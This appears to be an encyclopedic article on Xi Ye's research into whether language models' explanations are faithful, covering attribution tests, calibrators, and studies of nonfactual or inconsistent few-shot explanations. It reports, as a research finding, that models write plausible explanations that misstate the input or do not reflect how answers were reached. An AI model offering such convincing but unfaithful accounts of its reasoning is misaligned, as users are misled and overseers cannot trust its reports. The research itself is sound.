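# Xi Ye on the unreliability of explanations written by language models

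## Xi Ye and his first studies of model explanations, 2021 to early 2022

Xi Ye is a computer scientist who studies whether the explanations language models give for their answers reveal anything true about the model, and whether flawed explanations can still be useful. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Tsinghua University in 2018. He then did a PhD at the University of Texas at Austin under Greg Durrett, who has since moved to New York University. Durrett lists Ye's dissertation as *Steering Textual Reasoning with Explanations* (2024). Ye then became a postdoc at Princeton. In May 2026 his homepage still described him as a Princeton postdoc who would join the University of Alberta in January 2026, but Alberta's directory lists him as an assistant professor of computing science. He is scheduled to teach an introductory machine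 learning course there in fall 2026.

### Explanations, attributions and calibrators

In this line of work, an explanation can be a piece of text that a model writes to justify an answer, or that a person writes for an example the model will see. Such text matters most in few-shot prompting, where a user puts a few solved examples into the model's input and the model follows their pattern on a new question. The model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets) do not change. If the examples include explanations, the model writes one too.

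An explanation can also be a set of numbers called an attribution, which gives each word of the input a score for how much it mattered to the prediction. A program can show these scores as highlighting. Some attribution methods score pairs of words instead. Ye studied attributions first and written explanations afterwards.

Written explanations and highlighting can both persuade a reader without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what caused the answer. Suppose a model answers that two films are both documentaries, and the highlighting falls on the word "documentary" in each film's description. The highlighting doesn't show that the model compared the two words, but most readers would conclude that it did, because that is how they would have answered the question. Written explanations make this mistake even easier, since a sensible justification reads the same whether or not the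 model reached its answer that way.

Ye's early work also deals with black-box models, such as those a company offers as an online service. Users see the outputs of such a model but not its weights, so they cannot retrain it when it does badly on a new kind of text. They can instead train a calibrator, a small separate model that estimates whether the main model's answer is right. This makes selective prediction possible, in which the system answers only the questions it is likely to get right. The share of questions it answers is called its coverage.

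### Testing explanations with altered inputs

In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) found a way to measure the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. They assumed that an explanation should let a reader predict how the model will respond when the input changes. If the words an explanation highlights mattered to the model, changing them should change the answer at least some of the time. They studied reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question from a passage, using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that they trained for the task.

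The test has three steps:

1. State a hypothesis about the model, such as "the model compares the genres of the two films".
2. Build counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input that still look realistic, and run the model on them to see whether the hypothesis holds.
3. Go back to the original example and predict, from its explanation alone, how the model behaved on the altered versions.

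The third step uses only the explanation for the original input because an explanation helps little if one has to run the model on all the altered inputs anyway.

Their first example is the question about two documentaries, which the model, RoBERTa, correctly answers with yes. Two word-level methods, integrated gradients and DiffMask, give high scores to both occurrences of "documentary". The researchers replaced one occurrence with "romance", then the other, then both. A model that was comparing genres should have switched to no, but RoBERTa answered yes every time. The researchers' own pairwise method had given little weight to the links involving "documentary". Its explanation looked much less plausible than the other two, but only its explanation matched the model's behaviour. The researchers concede that the altered inputs are not entirely realistic, since one of the films is about smoking,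 an odd subject for a romance.

To repeat this on many examples without a person studying the highlights, they reduced each explanation to one number. For yes/no questions, it is the total score on the words that name the property being compared. If the question is whether two astronauts are both from Germany, those words are "French" and "German" in the passage. For pairwise methods, the total covers every pair that includes such a word. A total above some threshold counts as a prediction that the model's answer will change when those words change. Simulation accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

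The researchers' own attribution method uses RoBERTa's attention weights. RoBERTa is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers, and in every layer each word draws information from the other words in proportion to these weights. The weights alone are a poor guide to what the model used. An earlier method by Yaru Hao and colleagues gradually scales all the weights up from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the answer responds to each weight along the way. Ye and colleagues pointed out that the weights in upper layers depend on those in lower layers, so setting them all at once overrides that dependence and may distort the lower layers' scores. They instead scaled the weights of one layer at a time and let the model compute the other layers as usual. After doing this for every layer, they summed the results into a single score for each pair of words.

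They ran the test on three sets of questions. The yes/no questions and the "bridge" questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which many questions require facts from more than one passage. In a bridge question, the model has to find one fact before it can find another. For example, to say what a football federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992, it must first identify the father. The hypothesis for bridge questions was that the model reasons through both parts of the question instead of matching the main part alone. Two of the researchers each wrote a distracting sentence for every bridge question, such as one about a different player who won a different award in 1992. The researchers predicted that the distracting sentence would mislead the model if most of the attribution within the question fell on its main part.

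The last set came from an adversarial version of SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Other researchers had created this version by adding to the passages sentences that resemble the question but contain a wrong answer. The hypothesis was that the model would keep its answer through all of these attacks. The value taken from the explanation was the attribution on names and numbers in the question.

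| Test | Original examples | Accuracy from the model's own confidence | Best word-level method | Layer-by-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA yes/no | 50 | 64% | 72% | 84% |
| HotpotQA bridge | 50 | 66% | 76% | 78% |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 276 | 58.3% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

The new method clearly wins only on yes/no questions. With 50 original examples, it made 42 correct predictions against 36 (84% against 72%), while its lead on bridge questions comes from a single example. The researchers set each method's threshold to give the best accuracy on the same examples they were scoring. This inflates every method's accuracy, so the figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates of how the rule would do on new questions. On a measure that needs no threshold, the new method led 87.9 to 75.2 on yes/no questions but had no statistically significant lead over two of the word-level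 methods on bridge questions.

Ye and colleagues concluded that pairwise scores suit reading comprehension better than word-level scores, since the task is about relations between a question and a passage. That seems too broad, because Archipelago, another pairwise method they tested, reached only 56% accuracy on the yes/no questions. This was worse than every word-level method and barely above the 52% that comes from always guessing the more common outcome. Evidently, much depends on how the pairwise scores are computed. The layer-by-layer fix raised the original method's accuracy from 66% to 84% on yes/no questions, but by only 0.6 points on adversarial SQuAD.

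None of the methods could explain how the model responded to paragraph order. When the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, the model often changed its answer, probably because it had learned that answers tend to come early, and scores on words cannot show a preference for position. The researchers also left written explanations out of the test because they saw no good way to turn free text into an approximation of what the model had computed.

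### Using attributions to catch wrong answers

If attributions carry some information about how a model will behave, a program might use them to spot answers that are likely to be wrong. In his *Research Statement*, Ye presents his next study as that step. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, published at ACL in 2022, Ye and Durrett (2021) took a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and tested it on other kinds of questions. They treated the model as a black box that they could query but not retrain. On ordinary SQuAD, the model reached an F1 of 92.2, a score out of 100 for word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. F1 fell to 68.0 on adversarial SQuAD, 66.3 on HotpotQA and 62.1 on TriviaQA, whose passages come from the web.

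Their method starts with LIME or SHAP, two attribution techniques that need only a model's outputs. Both blank out different sets of words, query the model on each resulting version, and fit a weighted sum that approximates how the output depends on which words are present. Each word's weight in that sum is its score. LIME counts the versions closest to the original most heavily, while SHAP also gives a lot of weight to versions with only a few words left.

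A program then tags each word with its part of speech and whether it appears in the question, the passage or the predicted answer. It adds up the attribution scores within each category, which produces 78 features, such as the total attribution on proper nouns in the question. The calibrator also gets 78 features that describe the same categories without attribution, plus seven simple ones, such as the probabilities of the model's top five answers and the length of the passage.

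All of this goes into a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of several hundred decision trees. It is trained on 500 examples of the new kind of question, each labelled with whether RoBERTa answered correctly. Its score then replaces RoBERTa's own confidence.

To evaluate the calibrator, Ye and Durrett ranked the questions by its score and plotted the average F1 of the answers against coverage, from the few most trusted answers up to all of them. The area under this curve (AUC) is higher when the good answers come first. The comparison that bears on the paper's title is between the full calibrator and the same calibrator without the attribution features. These are the averages over 20 random splits of the data, with LIME as the source of the attributions:

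| Questions | Model's own confidence | Calibrator without explanations | Calibrator with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

The explanations helped a lot on adversarial SQuAD. When the system answered only the quarter of questions it was most confident about, F1 was 92.3, about what RoBERTa gets on ordinary SQuAD, compared with 82.9 without the explanations. This is probably because the planted sentences usually contain the wrong name. If the names in the question weighed heavily in the model's answer, the planted sentence probably didn't mislead it, and the calibrator can learn this pattern from a few hundred examples. But this also makes adversarial SQuAD an unusually easy test, since its errors are artificial and all of one kind. On the two natural datasets, the explanations added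 1.1 and 1.6 points, which are small gains but fairly steady across splits. LIME did slightly better than SHAP on all three datasets.

Even with 100 training examples instead of 500, the calibrator beat the version without explanations on every dataset. It is less clear whether it can work without any examples from the new domain. A calibrator trained on TriviaQA did better than raw confidence on HotpotQA (77.0 to 75.7), and the reverse also worked, but every attempt to transfer one to or from adversarial SQuAD failed. A calibrator trained on adversarial SQuAD scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, below the 75.7 from the model's raw confidence.

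Mixing ordinary SQuAD questions into the training data seems to help. After training on half SQuAD and half HotpotQA, the calibrator scored 91.7 on an even mix of ordinary and adversarial SQuAD, compared with 85.1 without explanations. The ordinary questions make this test set much easier, so the 91.7 can't be compared with the figures in the table.

The explanations added much less in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ye and Durrett applied an NLI model to two related tasks: judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Explanations raised the calibrator's accuracy from 74.0% to 75.0% on the question task and from 71.8% to 73.6% on the paraphrase task. The NLI model itself did little better than chance, with accuracies of 50.5%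 and about 57%. Each task has only two possible answers, so predicting whether the model is wrong amounts to solving the task. The calibrator could do this almost as well without explanations, and attributions for nearly random answers could add little.

Someone who does have the weights will often do better by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on the new questions. Ye and Durrett tried this with the same 500 examples. Fine-tuning the SQuAD model gave an AUC of 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well ahead of the calibrator, and on the two NLI-related tasks it reached roughly 80% accuracy. The calibrator stayed ahead only on TriviaQA, by 78.7 to 77.6. In question answering, a calibrator can only decide which answers to accept and cannot correct them. Fine-tuning improved the answers themselves, raising F1 on adversarial SQuAD from 68.0 to 84.3.

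The method also requires many queries. To compute the attributions for one question, the researchers queried the model on 2,048 altered versions of it (about 512 for the shorter NLI inputs), so screening a thousand questions takes about two million queries. Ye and Durrett acknowledge the problem and point out that the method still suits people who pay for access to a model rather than for each query. That restriction matters because the technique is meant for black-box services.

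Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), at the Technical University of Darmstadt, later took up the calibrator in *CATFOOD* and raised two other objections. They noted that it had used only black-box attribution methods, so nobody knew whether other explanations would work better. They added that summing scores by part of speech discards what the words mean, so a calibrator learns that proper nouns in the question mattered, but not which ones.

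They responded to the first objection by trying attributions based on attention weights and on gradients, which require access to the model's internals. They responded to the second by taking the highest-scoring words in the passage and the answer, compressing the model's internal representation of each word to ten numbers, and giving the calibrator the average as an extra input. They also added counterfactual questions written by larger language models to the question-answering model's training data. They expected that a model trained to tell near-identical questions apart would have more precise explanations.

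Combining the new features with the retrained models improved calibration on all the unfamiliar datasets they tried, most of all on adversarial SQuAD. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed. Retraining alone, with a calibrator that used only the model's confidence, already improved calibration accuracy by about 5% on average. With SHAP features in the calibrator, retraining improved accuracy by about 3% on two of three datasets and slightly lowered it on TriviaQA. The retrained models also answered more questions correctly.

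Sachdeva and colleagues also found that the models that were easier to calibrate tended to be those whose predictions changed little when only the top-scoring words remained in the passage. This suggests that a calibrator benefits more when importance is concentrated in a few words than when it is spread over many. Probably their most useful result in practice is that attention and gradient scores did about as well as SHAP, and sometimes better, without requiring thousands of queries, though a user of a black-box model cannot compute these scores.

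## The 2022 paper: unreliable explanations and how to use them

Ye and colleagues left written explanations out of their 2021 test. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) asked whether explanations in a few-shot prompt make a model's answers more accurate, and whether the explanations the model then writes agree with the passage it was given and with its own answer.

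### The models and the questions

Ye and Durrett tested four large models: Meta's openly released OPT and OpenAI's original GPT-3 (davinci), text-davinci-001, which they call InstructGPT, and text-davinci-002. OPT and GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next word, while OpenAI had trained the other two further on instructions and human annotations. The analysis mainly concerns InstructGPT, the most capable model available when they ran most of their experiments.

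Newer models have long since replaced all four. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would retire its three in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer repeat most of the study exactly. There seems to be no published rerun on current models.

Ye and Durrett built the first of their three datasets, SYNTH, so that a program could check every explanation. Each passage has eight short sentences, which form four pairs. In one example, the pairs are:

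| Who does what | Profession |
|---|---|
| Christopher agrees with Kevin | Kevin is a student |
| Tiffany agrees with Matthew | Matthew is a plumber |
| Mary hangs out with Danielle | Danielle is a student |
| James hangs out with Thomas | Thomas is a plumber |

The question is who hangs out with a student. Two people hang out with someone and two people have a link to a student, but only Mary fits both conditions. A model that matched only the verb would therefore be right half the time. The solved examples in the prompt took one of three forms:

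- **Few-shot without explanations:** "Mary".
- **Explain-then-predict (E-P):** "Because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle", followed by "the answer is Mary".
- **Predict-then-explain (P-E):** "Mary", followed by "because Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle".

With P-E, the model answers before it explains, so its explanation cannot affect the answer, though the explanations in the prompt still can.

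The second dataset, ADVHOTPOT, uses questions from HotpotQA that require two facts. Each question comes with the two paragraphs that contain those facts and two misleading paragraphs. Ye and Durrett first ran 1,000 questions through the model, then picked 125 that it had answered correctly and 125 that it had not. InstructGPT's score of about 50% on this set is therefore partly a result of how they chose the questions. They wrote the explanations for the prompt themselves and judged the answers by hand, because automatic scoring would mark "United States" wrong where the answer key has "US".

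E-SNLI is a natural language inference dataset with explanations written by people. In one item, a person in black is bowling, and the question is whether it follows that the person is a girl. The answer is "neither", because not every person is a girl.

Each dataset had 250 test questions. The prompts contained 16 solved examples for SYNTH, 6 for ADVHOTPOT and 32 for E-SNLI, roughly as many as would fit. Results vary with the examples in the prompt, so Ye and Durrett averaged them over five sets of examples for InstructGPT and three for the other models.

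### Small gains in accuracy, except for one model

| Model | Prompt | SYNTH | ADVHOTPOT | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Few-shot | 40.5% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| | E-P | 29.6% | 52.6% | 39.3% |
| | P-E | 40.2% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | Few-shot | 49.5% | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| | E-P | 47.1% | 54.1% | 40.4% |
| | P-E | 51.3% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | Few-shot | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| | E-P | 58.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
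| | P-E | 53.6% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Few-shot | 72.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| | E-P | 86.9% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| | P-E | 81.1% | 77.2% | 69.4% |

For the first three models, explanations either helped a little or lowered accuracy. Even with the better order for each dataset, InstructGPT gained only 3.7 points on SYNTH, 5.0 on ADVHOTPOT and 2.6 on E-SNLI. (The paper's running text mistakenly gives the E-SNLI accuracies, 56.8 and 59.4, as the ADVHOTPOT result.) E-P, the worse order for E-SNLI, cut InstructGPT's accuracy on that dataset by 15 points. Some of the model's E-P explanations made no use of the first sentence. For example, when told that a dog was running on grass and asked whether a dog was playing outside, it answered "true" and explained only that a dog playing outside is playing outside.

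Text-davinci-002 gained much more, including 14.9 points on SYNTH. Its gains on the other two datasets are less certain. On E-SNLI it gained 6.5 points with E-P, but its E-P accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across just three sets of examples.

These results softened the paper's original conclusion. The first version, from May 2022, was titled *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-Shot In-Context Learning*. Its abstract mentions only GPT-3 and reports that explanations did "not consistently improve performance", in contrast to recent successes on symbolic tasks. The October version reports small to moderate gains for three models and larger ones for text-davinci-002. Ye and Durrett still thought the type of task mattered, since explanations had helped most in program-like tasks such as adding integers. They also tried putting "Let's think step by step" before the explanations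 for GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but this did not significantly improve performance.

They could not say why text-davinci-002 was different, because OpenAI had not described how it trained the model. According to comments on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations written by people and on top-rated model outputs. That probably doesn't explain the difference, since the post suggests that OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 in a similar way. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) cite Fu and Khot's speculation that training on code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between the two generations.

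Newer models can still be sensitive to the explanations in a prompt. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports results for four models on E-SNLI with explanations from different sources. With randomly selected examples, the models' average accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 72.6% depending on the source, and it was highest with explanations written by people.

### Factuality and consistency

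Ye and Durrett judged the models' explanations on factuality, meaning whether an explanation agrees with the input text, and consistency, meaning whether a human reader would judge that the answer follows from the explanation. InstructGPT failed on factuality when asked for the nationality of the photographer behind the artwork for the song "Crestfallen". The passage describes the photographer, Yelena Yemchuk, as Ukrainian, but the model called her Croatian, the nationality of a different photographer in one of the misleading paragraphs. It failed on consistency when it correctly gave one man's birth year as 1835 and another's as 1808, but then said the first man was older.

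On SYNTH, a program could apply exact rules. Every explanation there has the form "B is [profession] and A [verb] B", although a model may put different names in the two places where B should appear. The rules are:

- An explanation is consistent if A is the model's answer, both Bs are the same person, and the verb and profession are the ones in the question.
- An explanation is factual if both of its halves appear word for word in the passage.

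For ADVHOTPOT and E-SNLI, the researchers read InstructGPT's explanations themselves. They did not rate factuality on E-SNLI, where explanations often depend on general knowledge that cannot be checked against the input. All these figures come from a single set of prompt examples, so the accuracies differ slightly from the averages above.

| Model and dataset | Order | Correct answers | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness |
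|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | E-P | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| | P-E | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| InstructGPT, ADVHOTPOT | E-P | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| | P-E | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| InstructGPT, E-SNLI | P-E | 62.0% | – | 98.8% | – |
| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | E-P | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| | P-E | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

The last column is the share of questions where the explanation was factual and the answer was right, or the explanation was nonfactual and the answer was wrong.

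The explanations usually supported the answers they came with, and misstating the passage was the more common failure. Ye and Durrett summarise their results this way, but E-P on SYNTH is an exception. There, explanations from InstructGPT, text-davinci-002 and OPT were consistent with their answers less often than they were factual (47.2% against 77.2% for OPT). In his 2023 talk *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye gives an example of a factual explanation that doesn't support its answer. Asked who helps a farmer, the model wrote that "Jessica is a farmer and Christopher helps Kelly", and answered Christopher. Both statements are in the passage, but they are unrelated.

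Factuality compares the explanation with the passage, and consistency compares it with the answer. Neither measures faithfulness, because an explanation can pass both tests even if the model reached its answer in some other way. With P-E, 95.2% of InstructGPT's explanations on SYNTH were consistent, although the model wrote all of them after answering. Ye and Durrett take the consistency results as evidence that a model's internal "reasoning" does not always match its explanation. This is reasonable for the inconsistent explanations, which leave out at least something that led to the answer. The consistent ones may still be unfaithful, and Ye and Durrett did not alter the inputs or explanations to check.

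### Why a false explanation often means a wrong answer

If an explanation misstates the passage, the answer is probably wrong. On SYNTH, this partly follows from the task's design. Suppose the model answers "Mary" and its explanation is both consistent and factual. To be consistent, the explanation must state that Mary hangs out with someone and that this person is a student, and since it is factual, both statements are in the passage, so the answer is right. Every wrong answer must therefore come with an explanation that is either nonfactual or inconsistent. If a model's explanations are nearly always consistent, nearly all its wrong answers must come with nonfactual ones.

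This fits the results for InstructGPT. With P-E, where almost all explanations were consistent, factuality matched correctness 89.6% of the time. The published percentages imply 120 of the 129 factual explanations came with right answers and 104 of the 121 nonfactual ones with wrong answers. With E-P, about a third of the explanations were inconsistent, so a wrong answer could easily come with two true but unrelated statements. The match rate fell to 66.5%, not much better than the 58.4% from assuming every answer was right.

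A further experiment in the paper's appendix supports this account. Ye and Durrett reversed the two halves of each explanation, so that it read "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student". InstructGPT's explanations were now consistent about 98% of the time with both E-P and P-E, and factuality matched correctness 97.2% of the time with E-P and 98.4% with P-E. But its E-P accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.6%, and text-davinci-002's fell from 86.9% to 75.3%. This is probably because a reversed explanation begins with the name of the answer. The model has to choose a person before it has written anything useful, so E-P differs much less from P-E.

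With text-davinci-002 and P-E, all of the reversed explanations counted as consistent and 86.0% as factual, but only 82.8% of the answers were correct. Under the published rules, every answer with a consistent and factual explanation should be correct, so accuracy should have been at least 86.0%. Either the program was less strict than those rules or a few questions had more than one valid answer.

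ADVHOTPOT is a better test of whether the link between false explanations and wrong answers holds in ordinary text, where a true explanation can support an answer to a slightly different question. The percentages for E-P imply that 48 of InstructGPT's 51 nonfactual explanations came with wrong answers, as did 47 of its 199 factual ones. A false explanation was thus a strong sign of a wrong answer, but only about half of the wrong answers had one.

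It is unclear how far this carries over to current models. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) also compares explanations for right and wrong answers, but it uses a different task, deciding whether two records refer to the same thing, and measures faithfulness instead of factuality. Without solved examples in the prompt, Claude 4.6's explanations were much more faithful when its answers were right. Adding solved examples removed most of that gap. ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1 showed almost no gap even without them.

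### Using flawed explanations to improve answers

Ye and Durrett's earlier calibrator relied on attributions, which take a lot of computation. A written explanation comes with the answer, so a program that could check the explanation could flag answers that may be wrong with much less computation.

Explanations on SYNTH are easy to check. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most likely answers under P-E, in order, and chose the first one whose explanation was factual. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. This shows that the model often had the right answer among its candidates, but SYNTH is a very favourable case, because anyone who can write a program to match these explanations against the passage could also write one that answers the questions directly.

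For the other two datasets, they replaced the exact check with a score for word overlap, called v, and trained a small calibrator to use it:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p holds the model's original probabilities, one for each of the three labels in E-SNLI or just one for the predicted answer in ADVHOTPOT. The calibrator appends v to p, multiplies the result by the weights W and adds the constants b. The softmax function turns the totals into new probabilities that add up to one. W and b contain few enough numbers to be learned from several dozen examples, which need correct answers but no explanations written by people.

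On ADVHOTPOT, the program finds the largest share of each explanation sentence's words that appear in any one paragraph of the passage. It uses the lowest of these shares as v, since one false sentence is enough to make an explanation nonfactual.

The Croatian photographer example shows how crude this measure is. (The calculation is an illustration, not from the paper.) Without "First" and "Second", the explanation's two sentences are "Crestfallen's artwork is done by Yelena Yemchuk" and "Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer". If "Crestfallen's" counts as a match for "Crestfallen", six of the seven words in the first sentence appear in the paragraph about the song (0.86). Four of the five words in the second appear in the paragraph about Yemchuk (0.80), so v is 0.80. If the model had correctly written "Ukrainian", the second sentence would have scored 1.0 and v would have been 0.86, so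 the error that makes the whole answer wrong lowers v by only 0.06.

Even so, the score helped. For E-SNLI, v is simply the share of the explanation's words that appear in the first sentence of the pair. These are the accuracies for InstructGPT, where the calibrators had 128 labelled examples, including the 32 in the prompt:

| Method on E-SNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Few-shot, no calibration | 56.8% |
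| P-E, no calibration | 59.4% |
| P-E, calibrated with probabilities only | 65.4% |
| P-E, calibrated with probabilities and v | 68.5% |

The explanation score accounts for the last 3.1 points of the 11.7-point gain. With only 32 labelled examples, it added nothing (64.2% against 64.4%). It is also unclear what v measures here, since factuality doesn't really apply to E-SNLI explanations, as Ye and Durrett acknowledge. Explanations for "neither" may tend to use words from outside the first sentence. If so, v would help the calibrator predict the label without showing whether the explanation was any good.

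On ADVHOTPOT, as in the earlier study, the calibrator only ranks the answers. Ye and Durrett again measured the ranking by AUC, but with accuracy in place of F1. Few-shot prompting scored 59.6, E-P scored 64.4, and E-P with a calibrator trained on 64 examples scored 68.8. Given E-P's average accuracy of 58.2%, a random ranking would score about 58 and a perfect one about 90. E-P alone was about a fifth of the way from random to perfect, and the calibrator raised it to about a third. That is a useful improvement from one extra number, but a system that relied on this ranking would still accept many wrong answers.

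### The risk to users

Ye and Durrett cautioned against deploying such explanations because they are grammatical and look convincing, so they may lead users to believe wrong answers. Their study didn't include users, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, later tested this in an experiment with 308 people. The participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Participants relied more on responses that included an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

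People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. Such contradictions would not help readers catch the most common failure in Ye and Durrett's study. The sentence about the Croatian photographer, for example, is consistent with the answer, so a reader can discover the mistake only by checking the passage.

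A program could do that checking for the user, but it would need to judge meaning, and word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. Ye and Durrett suggested using either a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another or a language model that learns to verify explanations from a few examples in its prompt.

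## Choosing better explanations and handing reasoning to a solver, 2023

The 2022 paper showed that explanations in a prompt bring uneven gains and that models often write false explanations. To address these problems, two of Ye's next papers looked for explanations that work better in the prompt, and another used the model only to translate the question into logic, leaving the reasoning to a separate program.

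### Which parts of an explanation matter

Models might copy only the format of the explanations in a prompt, without using their content. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* by damaging the explanations. Their tasks included joining the last letters of two words, so that "Bill Gates" gives "ls", and solving grade-school maths problems from the GSM dataset. They blanked out intermediate results, replaced them with wrong ones (which made the example answers wrong too), or removed the words and left only the letters or equations.

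| Explanations in the prompt | Last letters, text-davinci-001 | GSM, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 26.5% |
| Complete and correct | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| Some intermediate results blanked out | 21.5% | 29.5% |
| Wrong intermediate results | 67.5% | 16.5% |
| No words, only letters or equations | 46.5% | 45.5% |

Both the steps and the wording of the explanations mattered. Wrong explanations on GSM cut text-davinci-002's accuracy by 10 points, an exception to Ye and colleagues' claim that damaged explanations still beat having none. On the easier letter task, the same model scored 99.5% when given only examples with wrong letters, compared with 16.0% without explanations. It seems to have learned the procedure without copying the mistakes.

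Examples can also make up for each other's gaps. When half the examples left out the letters taken from each word and the other half left out the joining step, text-davinci-001 scored 82.0%, almost as much as with complete explanations. With only one type of incomplete example, it scored 21.5% or 68.0%, depending on the type. The effect was much smaller on real maths problems. On questions that need both addition and multiplication, text-davinci-002 scored 52.0% with a mixture of addition-only and multiplication-only examples, compared with 50.3% and 50.1% when all the examples were of one type.

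The researchers used this to choose examples for each new question q from a pool of 512. Their program picks one example at a time, always taking the candidate e with the highest value of

λ S(q, e) − (1 − λ) max S(e, e′)

Here S measures how similar two texts are, e′ ranges over the examples already chosen, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code, accuracy on GSM was 64.6% with random examples, 66.7% with the most similar ones and 68.2% with similar but varied ones. On E-SNLI, however, text-davinci-002 gained almost 9 points from similar examples and nothing more from adding variety.

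### Selecting explanations by their results

Ye and Durrett (2023), in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, kept the examples fixed and changed only their explanations. Across 16 random combinations of explanations for the same E-SNLI examples, code-davinci-002's accuracy ranged from 60.3% to 80.1%. With explanations written by crowdworkers, its accuracy was 71.8%, about the average for the random combinations.

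Their method searches for a good combination without needing any more labelled questions:

1. For each example in the prompt, show the model the other examples with their explanations, and have it write 40 explanations and answers of its own.
2. Keep up to eight explanations that lead to the right answer. In his 2023 talk, Ye illustrates this with a question about Charlie, who has 4 toys, and Dianna, who has twice as many. An explanation that puts their total at 8 instead of 12 is out.
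3. Take 256 questions without known answers. Have the model answer each one using 48 random combinations of explanations, and treat the most common answer as the correct label.
4. Rank the combinations by two cheap scores, described below.
5. Test the 16 best combinations under each score on the 256 questions, and keep the one that agrees most often with the labels from step 3.

Eight examples with eight explanations each allow about 17 million combinations, too many to run them all, so the method needs scores that take little compute. It uses two, both computed from prompts that contain a single example. One counts how often the model's answers agree with the voted labels. The other measures the probability the model assigns to the explanations and answers of the remaining examples. Adding up the scores of the individual explanations in a combination gives a rough score for that combination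 without running it.

Ye and Durrett also tried a random search with the same amount of computation. These are the averages over four sets of examples:

| Dataset | Original explanations | Best found by random search | Best found by the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM (maths) | 62.6% | 64.6% | 66.0% |
| ECQA (common sense) | 77.0% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| E-SNLI (inference) | 75.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
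| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | 71.3% | 70.7% | 71.6% |

The paper's running text gives smaller gains for ECQA and E-SNLI (4.3 and 7.1 points) than its results do (6.0 and 7.6). Random search accounts for nearly all of the gain on E-SNLI and about half of it on GSM and ECQA, so most of the benefit comes from trying many combinations and checking them against voted labels, and less from the ranking. StrategyQA barely improved. Given a single example from it, the model mostly did worse than guessing, which made the first low-compute score useless.

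The gains also shrink when a user samples many answers to each question and takes the most common one. With 40 samples, the original explanations reached 80.1% on GSM and the selected ones 81.2%.

Ye and Durrett note that the selected explanations don't necessarily look better or more plausible to people. Their search rewards only correct answers on new questions, and an explanation may be selected because it combines well with the others. One E-SNLI example asks whether "three girls are playing basketball" follows from a sentence about a young man hitting a ball. The crowdworker had explained that there are either three girls or one young man, but the selected explanation is just "The answer is no." A StrategyQA example asks whether U2's first album fits into an episode of Peppa Pig, which lasts about five minutes. The original explanation gives the album's length as 42 minutes 52 seconds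 and the selected one gives it as 38 minutes, though the answer is no either way. The results were better in maths, where 31 of the 32 selected explanations the researchers checked were valid.

The text that helps a model most can be useless as a justification. Ye and Durrett measured only the accuracy of the answers, not whether the explanations the model then wrote were more truthful. Their method addresses the small gains reported in the 2022 paper, but not its findings about false explanations.

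### Leaving the reasoning to a solver

In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided answering a question into parsing it, planning a solution and carrying out the plan. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model does all three, writing its reasoning steps before the answer. In program-aided prompting, the model writes a short program for the computer to run, which prevents arithmetic errors but still requires the model to plan. Their method, SatLM, leaves only the parsing to the model.

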